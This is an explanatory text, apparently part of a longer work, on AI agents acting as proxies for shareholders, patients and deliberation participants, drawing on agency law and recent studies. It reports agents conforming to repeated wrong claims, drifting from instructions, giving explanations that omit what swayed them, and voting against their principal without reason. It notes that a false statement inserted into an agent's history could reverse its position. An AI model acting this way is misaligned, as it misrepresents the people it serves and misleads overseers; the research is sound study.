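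To estimate an accuracy *a* to within a margin *m*, she needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*²

votes. For an accuracy of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196. If she spent three minutes on each proposal, the test would take her nearly ten hours, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to save her.

Showing that the agent beats a baseline can take even longer. Suppose that in 100 votes, only the agent is right on ten and only the board rule is right on five, which fits the 85 and 80 matches in the earlier example. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would still be right on at least ten of those 15 votes about 15% of the time. With 300 votes and the same proportions, the chance would fall to about 2%.

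These calculations assume that each vote is an independent test. But campaigners often file nearly identical proposals at many companies, and an agent that gets one right will probably get the others right. Testing the agent on twenty copies of a proposal may reveal little more than testing it on one, so a smaller set of varied proposals can be more useful than a long list of similar ones.

The provider can spread the work across its clients. If 500 clients each voted on ten past proposals, the provider could estimate the agents' average accuracy to within a percentage point or two. Each client should vote before seeing their agent's answer, and the provider would have to keep these votes out of the agents' records until the test ended. The investor would still learn little about their own agent from the average.

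An agent can also score well overall while failing on the votes she cares about most. Her mandate requires it to refer aviation proposals to her. If 6 of 200 test proposals concern aviation and the agent wrongly votes on all 6 but handles the rest correctly, it still scores 97%. She would learn more from testing it on 20 proposals whose link to aviation is easy to miss, at companies such as an aircraft-parts maker or the refinery that sells mostly jet fuel. If the agent refers all 20 to her, she can be fairly confident that it would catch at least 83% of similar cases. If it misses one, she can see what to add to its instructions.

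## Handling questions the instructions do not cover

Suppose shareholders propose that a large bank stop lending money for new aircraft. The investor lets her agent vote on climate proposals, most of which she supports. Her mandate excludes airlines, aircraft makers and airports but not banks, and her record contains nothing about lending. If she excluded those industries to protect airline jobs, she would probably oppose the proposal. If she excluded them because she distrusts airlines' climate plans, she might support it, since cutting off loans doesn't rely on those plans. Even if the agent did well in its tests, it still has to decide whether to vote, abstain or ask her.

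### The legal rule for silence

Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has authority only if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way. To guide that belief, section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, allows the agent to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In the casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

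Under the same section, an agent that knows what the principal meant by an instruction must follow that meaning, even if a stranger would read the words differently. If it doesn't know, it must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal.

So the agent can't vote yes just because a bank isn't an airline. If the investor has told it that she fears for her colleagues' jobs, it has to take that into account, even though her mandate lists only types of company. If the record contains only the words "except aviation", a reasonable reader would see that she might object to this proposal, but that the words don't settle whether she would.

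In another of the casebook's examples, a photographer authorises her business manager to deposit cheques, and the manager understands that she may do nothing else. Small print on the back of one magazine's cheque says that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. On the wording of section 2.02, the manager has no authority to give up those claims, because she doesn't believe that the photographer wants her to. The investor's agent would be in a similar position if the last paragraph of a climate proposal changed shareholders' rights.

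Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies these rules to software. He notes that an agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification, and that each request uses some of the time she hoped to save. The rule also depends on the meanings known to the agent, and Kolt doubts that it is easy to establish what an AI agent "knows". For a proxy with a written record, the provider could treat everything in the record as known. A human reviewer could then use the same record to judge whether the agent's vote was a reasonable reading of it.

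### Why instructions run out

Economists and lawyers who study contracts doubt that writing longer instructions could ever let the investor avoid all of these cases. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas.

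Several of the reasons they list apply to her mandate. She didn't think of banks. Even if she had, she would also have needed to think of insurers, leasing companies and travel agents, and writing a rule for each could take longer than voting. She can also recognise some distinctions that she can't easily describe, such as the one between a serious climate plan and a token one. And she may do better to leave some matters open on purpose, because she will know more about a proposal once somebody has written it. Economists call this planned renegotiation, and it requires the agent to come back to her when the time comes.

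Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem. A designer may reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room and never mention the vase that later appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows that her employer and the courts would treat breaking it as wrong, and she would think it wrong herself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their instructions.

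Language models have since learned many such norms from text, which helps a proxy with some of the gaps in its instructions. Nobody should have to tell it not to sell the investor's vote. But the proxy can't use norms to decide how to vote on the bank. Shareholders are voting on aircraft loans because they disagree about them, so there is no shared rule to apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning a person's preferences as separate research problems. A model that confuses the two will fill the gap with a popular opinion and treat it as an implied term of the investor's mandate.

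### Relatives who decide for patients

Families of unconscious patients also face questions that the patient's instructions don't cover. Most people never write an advance directive, a statement of the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, existing directives often don't address the patient's actual situation. So a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to work out what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have measured how well surrogates do this.

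*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the decision should follow the answer.

Surrogates do rather badly on the factual question. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), found that they were right about 68% of the time. In studies of this kind, people who can still speak for themselves say what treatment they would want in hypothetical cases, and their surrogates try to predict the answers. Researchers can then score the predictions, but they can't learn what the same people would want once they were really ill. The figure also needs a baseline. If two-thirds of patients want a treatment, a doctor who always gave it would be about as accurate as the surrogates. Still, many of these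 surrogates had known the patient for decades and were wrong about one time in three, so an agent that has known the investor for an hour shouldn't be confident about what she would want on questions her instructions don't cover.

Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review by Auriemma and colleagues, who found that most people's wishes about end-of-life care stay stable over time and as their health changes, but those of around 30% change unpredictably. For those patients, a directive that was accurate when they signed it may no longer be a good guide.

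Some people may not want their predicted choice to be decisive, which weakens the moral claim. A patient might prefer to let his daughter decide, even if she decides differently from how he would have. Research on patients' attitudes mostly points the other way, suggesting that if a computer predicted their wishes more accurately, most would want doctors to use it, even where it conflicted with what their surrogates preferred. A shareholder can easily settle the question in advance by stating in her mandate whether the agent may ever depart from its best prediction of her vote.

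### A predictor trained on the patient

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a computer program in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use large surveys to learn how treatment wishes vary with age, religion, education and similar traits. It would then estimate what a particular patient probably wanted. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007, well before large language models.

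Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient, because it would rest on what people like him want rather than on his own values or reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version designed to meet this objection. Their personalised predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

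The closest test came from two of their critics, Starke and Jox, and colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built one model from demographic facts, one from the kind of data found in medical records, and a third that added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. But the study covered only one decision, and its models learned from survey answers, so it did not test a language model trained on someone's letters and emails.

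Earp and colleagues reply to several objections:

- **Accuracy.** Language models can contradict themselves, and their answers shift with the way a question is framed. Earp and colleagues answer that people are prone to framing effects too, and that only experiments can show which does better. They are right about the experiments. They also cite an accuracy of about 85%, but this appears to be Park and colleagues' relative score, which flatters the model.
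- **Checking.** Nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who never recovers. A patient who does recover may no longer want what he would have wanted before. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies equally to predictions by relatives. They would compare all the methods on hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who were about to lose capacity.
- **Understanding.** Some critics think that respecting a patient means grasping his reasons, which a statistical model can't do. Earp and colleagues reply that it depends on what "understanding" means. A more practical test is to change the person's reason and see whether the prediction changes. An agent told that the investor fears for jobs should vote differently on the bank from one told that she distrusts airlines.

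Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's writings contain relevant evidence of what he wanted, people can read it directly and will get more of the context. If the writings lack such evidence, the predictor will give a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want.

This is a strong argument about the two extremes, but many of a proxy's decisions fall between them. The investor's remark about her colleagues' jobs doesn't mention banks, yet it is good evidence of her view on the aircraft loans. Relatives at a bedside, or an investor with hundreds of ballots, may not have time to find such a remark in pages of interview notes and draw the inference. Marchegiani's argument does suggest a safeguard, which is that the agent should show the passages it relied on and treat the vote as unsettled if it can't find any.

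A proxy for the investor has an advantage over a medical predictor because the investor is conscious and can be reached by phone. When the record doesn't cover a question, the agent can ask her. If it guesses instead, she can tell it afterwards whether it guessed right.

### What a model supplies when the record is silent

An agent that neither asks nor abstains will fall back on the model's default, much as a board follows its own policy for unmarked proxy cards. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured such defaults in medicine by giving four language models two patient cases, one about cancer and one about heart trouble. He asked each model for a recommendation and a rating from 1 to 5 of how aggressive the treatment was. In one version the patient stated no preference, and in twelve others the patient expressed a view, such as that quality of life matters more than length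 of life.

When patients had stated no preference, GPT-5.2's treatment recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Such a patient's treatment would therefore depend partly on which company's model the clinic had bought. GPT-5.2's recommendations were also a point more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient, so a single label for a model's "values" could mislead.

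The models' responses to patients who stated their values are more worrying. All four models acknowledged those values every time, but on average their ratings moved by only about half a point to 1.1 points from the version in which the patient stated none. Where Basu expected a preference to push treatment in a particular direction, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved that way in only 62.5% of cases, though DeepSeek-R1's always did. When GPT-5.2 had to list the patient's values before answering, its average shift fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.58 points.

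Two cases, run once each, are far too few to rank the models, and the models rated their own recommendations. A small shift isn't always a mistake, since some of the preferences had little to do with how aggressive treatment should be. But the results are a good reason not to take an agent's explanation as proof that the person's preferences affected its decision. The investor's agent might write that it voted yes "given your concern for airline workers" when it would have voted yes for anyone.

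Defaults can also reflect a moral position that few users would suspect. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient in dilemmas about rare diseases. A patient would want to know if their proxy did the same. It isn't clear whether experts would choose differently, because another language model wrote the dilemmas and clinical ethicists have not yet answered them.

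Sometimes a default is a fairly good guess about people in general. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan, hardship at work and other respects. They estimate that the model identified the choice most people would make in 86% to 92% of pairs. The model's choice also predicted a person's answer better than another person's choice did.

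A proxy that predicts the majority's choice well can still be wrong about an individual much of the time. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every question, and a model identifies the majority's choice 90% of the time. It will match a randomly chosen person on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58% of questions. It would match someone who usually sides with the minority less often than a coin flip would. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study cannot establish whether models can predict particular individuals' choices.

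Giving the model a few examples of a person's choices may not fix this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers tried to predict which of two patients a person would choose to receive a transplant. Adding 20 of the person's earlier decisions to the prompt gave the language models little or no systematic improvement. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose. However, kidney cases have a fixed set of features, which makes them much easier for a small network than shareholder proposals, where one sentence can change the decision.

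The investor's provider can test for defaults by borrowing Basu's design. It would run each uncertain ballot once with her record, once with no record, and once with the relevant preference reversed. If the agent gives a yes vote a probability of 72% with her record, 70% with none and 69% with the reversed preference, her record has almost no effect. The reversed run is needed because she may agree with the default. Her record and an empty one would then produce the same vote, but the reversed record should produce a different one if the agent is using it.

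The same test might help explain why agents wrote similar opinions on Habermolt. A provider could reverse part of a user's memory and see whether the agent's opinion changed.

### Voting as she would if she knew more

Perhaps the agent should fill a gap by predicting the investor's considered preference. Philosophers and AI researchers call such an idealised wish extrapolated volition. This approach is attractive because people make mistakes about facts. The investor may assume that a proposal would stop a bank from lending to airlines, when it covers only loans for private jets. If so, a vote against it would do nothing for her colleagues.

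Correcting a mistake like that is ordinary interpretation. Section 2.02 tells an agent to consider her objectives as well as her words, and Kolt notes that a reasonable reading can sometimes depart from an explicit instruction. But the agent might go much further and predict that after a week's study she would stop worrying about airline jobs and support the whole proposal. Acting on that prediction would replace one of her values with another. Agency law gives little support to this because, as DeMott explains, an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

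It is also unclear who would check the extrapolation. The provider could, but it built the agent and may have its own view of what informed people think. Having the model check itself would be circular, because the defaults that fill gaps in her record would also influence which facts it selected as important and how it predicted she would react to them. It is therefore nearly impossible for her to refute a confident claim that "you would agree if you knew more" unless she studies the issue herself.

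The person being represented can test the agent on a sample of past proposals. She would vote on twenty, read a briefing on each with the best case from both sides, and vote again. The agent would predict her second votes without seeing them. If she changed her mind on four, an agent that always predicted no change would get 16 out of 20, so only a higher score would be evidence that the agent can anticipate how information would change her votes. Slanted briefings could make a slanted agent look accurate, and twenty proposals would give only a rough answer.

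Until an agent has passed a test like this, the safest use of extrapolation is to decide when to ask her. The agent would predict how she would vote today and how she would vote after a briefing. If the predictions match, it can treat the vote like any other. If they differ, it should send her the fact that accounts for the difference: "This proposal covers private jets only. Does that change your view?" She then benefits from the agent's reading and decides for herself whether to change her mind.

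### When to act, abstain or ask

An agent needs a rule for telling a settled vote from an unsettled one. Suppose the investor gives a wrong vote a cost of 10, an abstention a cost of 2 and a question a cost of 1. In other words, she would accept five abstentions, or answer ten questions, to avoid one wrong vote. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's preferred vote is the one she would cast. Voting has an expected cost of

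10 × (1 − *p*).

The agent should vote without asking her only if *p* is above 0.9, because only then is the expected loss from voting, 10 × (1 − *p*), less than 1, the loss from asking. If it can't reach her, it should abstain unless *p* is above 0.8, because the loss from abstaining is 2.

| Probability of being right | Expected cost of voting | If it can ask | If it can't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
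| 95% | 0.5 | Vote | Vote |
| 85% | 1.5 | Ask | Vote |
| 70% | 3.0 | Ask | Abstain |

If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she would vote no on the aircraft loans, it should ask her, and abstain if it can't. Under her mandate, the agent already abstains when her record "does not settle" a vote, and these thresholds would define that phrase. Votes the mandate excludes, such as those at airlines, still go to her however confident the agent is.

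In general, if a wrong vote has a loss of *L* and the best alternative has a loss of *c*, the agent should vote only when *p*, its probability of being right, is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. If a mistake would have a loss of 50 instead of 10, and asking a question still has a loss of 1, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

How bad she rates each mistake depends on what she thinks a proxy is for. If she cared only about the final count, a wrong vote would be twice as bad as an abstention, because it takes one vote from the right side and adds one to the wrong side. The agent should then vote whenever it couldn't ask her and was more than 50% sure. She rates a wrong vote five times as bad because she also minds having her shares voted against her views, whatever the result. At companies that count abstentions as votes against, abstaining when she would have voted yes does as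 much harm as a wrong vote, so the 80% threshold no longer applies there.

The rule also assumes that she answers. If she replies to a question with probability *r*, and the agent abstains when she doesn't, asking costs

1 + 2 × (1 − *r*).

Asking is therefore better than abstaining only if *r* is more than one half. An agent whose principal ignores most of its questions should stop sending them, or send fewer and better ones. Each question probably also becomes more annoying as the number grows. A question that settles many votes, such as why she made her exception for aviation, can be worth asking even when the agent is fairly sure about each individual vote.

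This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. Suppose it is 95% confident on each of 100 votes but right on only 80. It casts all 100, and the 20 mistakes bring a loss of 200, when asking about every vote would have brought a loss of 100. Underconfidence also does harm. An agent that is 85% confident on each vote but right 95% of the time will ask 100 questions, for a loss of 100, when voting would have brought a loss of only 50.

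Some evidence suggests that a language model's average confidence can roughly match its accuracy. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted the treatment choices of computer-generated patients. Given one earlier choice, it was right 75.5% of the time and reported an average confidence of 75.6. Given five, it was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of about 79.

The investor's agent needs to identify which votes are doubtful, as well as get its average confidence right. If it reported 79% on every ballot, it would ask her about all of them, and she might as well vote herself. Suppose half its predictions are right 95% of the time and the other half 63%, and it can tell which are which. Its average confidence is still 79%, but it can cast the first half of the votes itself and ask about the rest, which lowers the average cost per vote from 1 to 0.75.

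The provider can check the claims that matter most by collecting votes where agents said they were 95% sure and comparing them with the principals' own choices. Fifty such votes are enough to reveal a serious problem. If the claims are accurate, the chance of six or more mistakes is only about 4%. If the agents are really right 80% of the time, the chance of six or more mistakes is about 95%.

Those fifty votes should include cases that the records don't cover, because a model that is well calibrated on familiar climate proposals can still be badly overconfident about a bank. The provider can create such cases by hiding part of a record. For a vote at an airline, for example, it could delete every line about aviation from the investor's file and run the agent again. The agent's confidence should fall. If it is still 95% sure how she would vote, that confidence isn't based on anything she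 said about aviation.

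## Taking part in a discussion in which views change

A ballot doesn't change between the time the agent reads it and the time the agent votes. In a discussion, other people give reasons, propose amendments and offer compromises that might have changed the investor's mind if she had been there, so her agent has to decide whether to change its position for her.

### The objection in Robert's Rules

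Many American clubs, associations and boards run their meetings by a manual called Robert's Rules of Order. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, an ordinary assembly should not count proxy votes unless the law or its own bylaws provide for them, because proxy voting is "incompatible with the essential characteristics of a deliberative assembly". Wilson (2012), in *Fundamental Principles of Parliamentary Law*, gives two reasons. Members form their opinions by deliberating face to face, so only those in the room should vote. Membership is also "individual, personal, and nontransferable", so a member can't hand her vote to someone else.

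According to the manual, a board has not approved a proposal even if every member approves it separately, because the members never met to discuss it.

Companies are different because shareholders can sell their shares, and *Proxy Rules* quotes the manual on this contrast. If an investor can sell her vote along with her shares, there is little reason to stop her from lending it. This answers the point about transfer, but the point about debate still applies whenever shareholders talk before they decide, as they would in the investor assemblies that Fulay and colleagues propose.

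Slaughter points out in *Proxies* that people who vote in advance cannot adjust their votes to the debate or to amendments. The holder of a directed proxy attends the meeting but cannot adjust the vote either, because the holder may vote only as instructed. The holder of a general proxy can do whatever seems best at the meeting, but the debate then shapes the holder's opinion, not the absent member's. To meet the objection fully, the investor's agent would have to listen to the debate and respond as she would have.

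### How far discussion moves people

The objection matters more if people often change their minds in discussion. The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to talk, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the aim is to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue more deeply, so these polls try to measure considered preferences.

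Discussion can change views substantially. In 2025, 175 registered voters in Pennsylvania spent a weekend discussing 65 policy proposals. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports that support for defending Taiwan with military aid rose from 35% to 69%, and support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25% to 50%. Support for free college tuition fell from 59% to 47%. Proxies voting on the participants' first answers would have produced a majority for free tuition but not for aid to Taiwan, the reverse of the participants' views after the discussion. However, the organisers chose these results as highlights, and their announcement gives no figures for a comparison group.

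A comparison group matters because people also change their answers when they simply take a survey twice. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online polls, with 6,342 participants in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023, and control groups that answered both surveys without taking part. They measured how much people changed places relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

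τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

If one participant supports a proposal more than another before the discussion and less afterwards, that pair has reversed. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. On the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, so about 38% of pairs reversed with discussion and 35% without it. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%. A larger share of pairs reversed among participants than in the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, but the difference was small, and most of the reversals would have happened if people had just answered again without a discussion.

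After discussion in 2022, participants' views were more spread out on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group. Agents that always drift towards agreement would not reproduce this.

Goyal and colleagues also looked at what people said in a third event, with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. Groups in which speakers expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and so did their members who never spoke on it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their claims with examples or anecdotes, but not when they raised new ideas. These results don't prove that the speeches changed anyone's mind, since people may have formed their views from the briefing papers and then expressed them.

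People can also do some of the rethinking alone. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), more of the change in participants' views came before the group met if they had first reflected privately with an AI guide, but their overall change was no different from other participants'. An investor who can't attend a discussion might therefore do some of this rethinking at home if her agent sent her the arguments.

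### Rebuilding the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) re-created the poll with AI agents. For each of six language models, they made 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. Each agent received one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

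The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. To test whether the debate made a difference, Jang and colleagues also ran a "sealed monologue", in which each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. In another version of the debate, each agent's first-round prompt included the side its real person had taken at the start.

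The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, side restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
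| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents did badly at every stage. In five of the six models, their initial views differed significantly from the panel's. Reading the arguments made the panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five models. After the debate, most agents in each of the six models favoured halting construction, whereas the panel favoured resuming it. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, and giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel.

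The monologues and debates produced similar results, differing by at most 9 points. In four of the six models, agents that had talked only to themselves ended closer to the real panel than agents that had debated. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in debates on other Korean policy questions. Agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases in debates and 39% to 44% in monologues. Most of the movement didn't depend on anything another agent had said, but other agents had some influence, because individual groups ended up differently more often than two runs of the same monologue did.

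The attributed source of an argument strongly affected whether agents changed their position. Jang and colleagues showed each agent a statement against its position and varied only the label identifying who had made it. When the statement was attributed to another participant, between 10% and 57% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. When it was attributed to the agent's own last turn, 81% to 93% switched. An agent's earlier statements therefore seem to keep its position stable, but anyone who could insert a false statement into its history could probably reverse that position.

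Restating the agent's side had a similar effect. It brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mainly because agents took the side they were given. Between 30% and 49% of the agents given a side were given the opposite of the one they had chosen after reading the arguments, and at least 88% of those agents ended on the side they were given.

The real panel's figures look steady partly because they leave out the undecided, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end. Across the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. Most of the visible change came from undecided people making up their minds, and a proxy for one of them would have had no stated position to defend.

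The poll's organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals. Their agents were given just five facts about each person and had reasoning switched off, and the agents' debates were far shorter than the panel's three-day session. An agent built from a long interview might do better. Still, the study is strong evidence that a lively exchange of arguments doesn't show that agents are responding to one another, let alone responding as their principals would.

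### Conformity and drift

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) arranged online discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four and recorded each person's private opinion before and after. They then built a digital twin of each person from demographic facts, the person's starting opinion and reasons, and their first public post. When twins based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B held the discussions themselves, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.34, compared with 0.10 among the real people.

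One participant strongly disagreed at the start that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still called them biased in the last round. The participant's twin said its view had changed and ended up strongly agreeing. Further training on other people's discussions brought the average convergence to 0.06, much closer to the human level, but there were still errors in predicting how individuals would change their views.

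Chuang and colleagues link the excess convergence to twins responding too strongly to their partners. The Shin-Kori results suggest another explanation. If two agents start at 1 and 6 on a six-point scale and both drift to a model default of 4, they will seem to move towards each other even if neither has read the other's messages. The twins had no sealed monologue to rule this out.

Other experiments test conformity on factual questions, where researchers know which answer is right. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small models a question, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned a correct answer 66.5% of the time. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised this rate to 79.4%, while a request to double-check led to a rate of only 10.3%. Much of what looks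 like deference to a group may therefore be a response to repeated text. An opponent could exploit this in a discussion by posting the same claim several times.

An agent that gives in hasn't necessarily dropped the information behind its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted agents then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of the agents gave in. Nobody had written "Spain", so Ni and Zou looked for it in the model's internal activity as it gave its second answer. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the group's answer still represented the original country clearly more often than an unrelated one. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise and not a belief, but it shows that a changed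 answer can be a poor sign of persuasion.

They also found that hiding an agent's own earlier answer raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89% in one model. In Jang and colleagues' policy debates, restating the agent's own survey answer cut the rate of changing sides from 40–49% to 0–15%. Keeping the investor's position visible to her agent is an easy way to stop the agent from drifting away from it.

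*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. Models' own opinions are unstable too. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), only 31.5% of conversations ended with the model taking the same position on the fifth turn as on the first, and many of the shifts were towards the user's side.

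### A legislature of student agents

After students in the Stanford class had trained their agents, the instructors put the agents in a simulated legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Under the rules described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, each agent had 100 tokens, which it could offer to other agents in return for their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it, whatever the agent wrote later. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but couldn't redirect the agents or veto their decisions.

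One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the two he cared about more. He said this trade matched his preferences better than anything else the agent did. The agent had not been trained to trade this way, and the instructors accept that the trade may have been a fluke.

Another agent voted against its student's view on all three proposals, made no successful offers and gave no clear reason. A third student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most, also without a clear explanation. She suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. An earlier deal could also have caused the switch, because the software enforced any deal an agent accepted.

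These observations come from one class on one day, and some could easily be due to chance. An agent that was right 62% of the time, the average in the earlier test, would get all three votes wrong about 5% of the time if its errors were independent. Among 30 such agents, there would be an 82% chance that at least one got all three wrong, even if the debate and the deals had no effect.

The agents' spending is harder to explain as ordinary errors in learning preferences. Many of them paid other agents who were already voting the way they wanted. If a proposal is losing 14 to 16, winning over two opponents would pass it, but paying two supporters wouldn't change the result. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

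The instructors concluded that an agent needs to know what its principal would fight for, what they would trade away and what they would never concede. Almost none of the students had told their agents this, and a list of ten yes-or-no answers doesn't include it.

### Three reasons for a shift

Suppose the investor's agent joins a group drafting a letter to companies about emissions. Because of her exception for aviation, it asks the group to leave airlines out. Another member suggests asking airlines only to publish their fuel use, and by the end of the discussion her agent supports the idea. The agent's change of position has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

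If she was worried about jobs, she might have been persuaded herself, because fuel reporting doesn't threaten them. An agent that refused to change its position would then fail the test of outcome equivalence.

The absent person's agent might have given up her position because everyone else supported the idea, or because it drifted back to its default as the conversation grew longer. If so, it should return to her position.

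Or she may have changed her mind for reasons of her own, such as a new job. Her record then needs correcting.

The provider can look for signs of yielding by running the agent again under different conditions. In the first run, it could ask for the agent's position with no discussion. In the second, it could show the agent the others' conclusions without their reasons. In the third, it could show the agent the argument about fuel use once, without saying who made it or how many people agreed. If the agent shifts in either of the first two runs, the argument wasn't needed to move it, but if it shifts only in the third, the argument probably mattered. The provider should repeat each run several times, because agents sometimes change their answers for no reason.

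The provider shouldn't rely instead on the agent's own account of why its position changed. Hu and Qu found that models' explanations rarely mentioned the pressure that had swayed them.

Even a shift that depends on the argument may reflect what persuades the model rather than her. The provider can check for this by changing the reason in her record and rerunning the agent, as it would for an uncertain ballot. But a rerun can't reveal that she has changed jobs if her record doesn't mention it, so somebody has to ask her.

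### Four policies for changing position

The investor can decide in advance how her agent should respond when others in a discussion challenge her position. The agent needs different information about how much she cares, depending on which policy she chooses.

| Policy | What the agent does about airlines' fuel use | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the stated position | Keeps asking for airlines to be left out | Her position, and which points matter most if speaking time is short |
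| Concede within set limits | Accepts the idea in return for something she values more | How much each point is worth to her, and what she would never accept |
| Predict her response | Accepts the idea if it expects that she would have been persuaded | Her reasons, how firmly she holds them, and how she has responded to arguments before |
| Adjourn and ask | Sends her the argument and waits for an answer | Which points are important enough to interrupt her |

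Holding the position is the easiest policy to check, because the absent member can compare what the agent said with what she told it. It makes the agent something like a directed proxy. The software should restate her position to the agent before every turn, since agents seem to drift much less when it does. But the agent will keep opposing a request that she might have welcomed. If every member sends an agent that never changes position, the group could skip the discussion and vote. And if a member is undecided, as more than a third of the Shin-Kori panel were, the agent can only abstain or ask them.

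The agent can concede within her limits only if she has put values on the different outcomes. Suppose the letter also has to set a target for power companies. She gives 10 points to leaving airlines out, 7 to asking them only for fuel figures, 20 to a 7% yearly emissions cut at power companies and 12 to a 5% cut. She would never accept a call for airlines to reduce flights. If the group offers to leave airlines out but ask power companies for a 5% cut, she gets 10 + 12 = 22 points. If it offers to ask airlines for fuel figures and power companies for a 7% cut, she gets 7 + 20 = 27. An agent that knew only her preferred outcomes would find that each offer met one of her preferences and not the other, so it couldn't choose between them.

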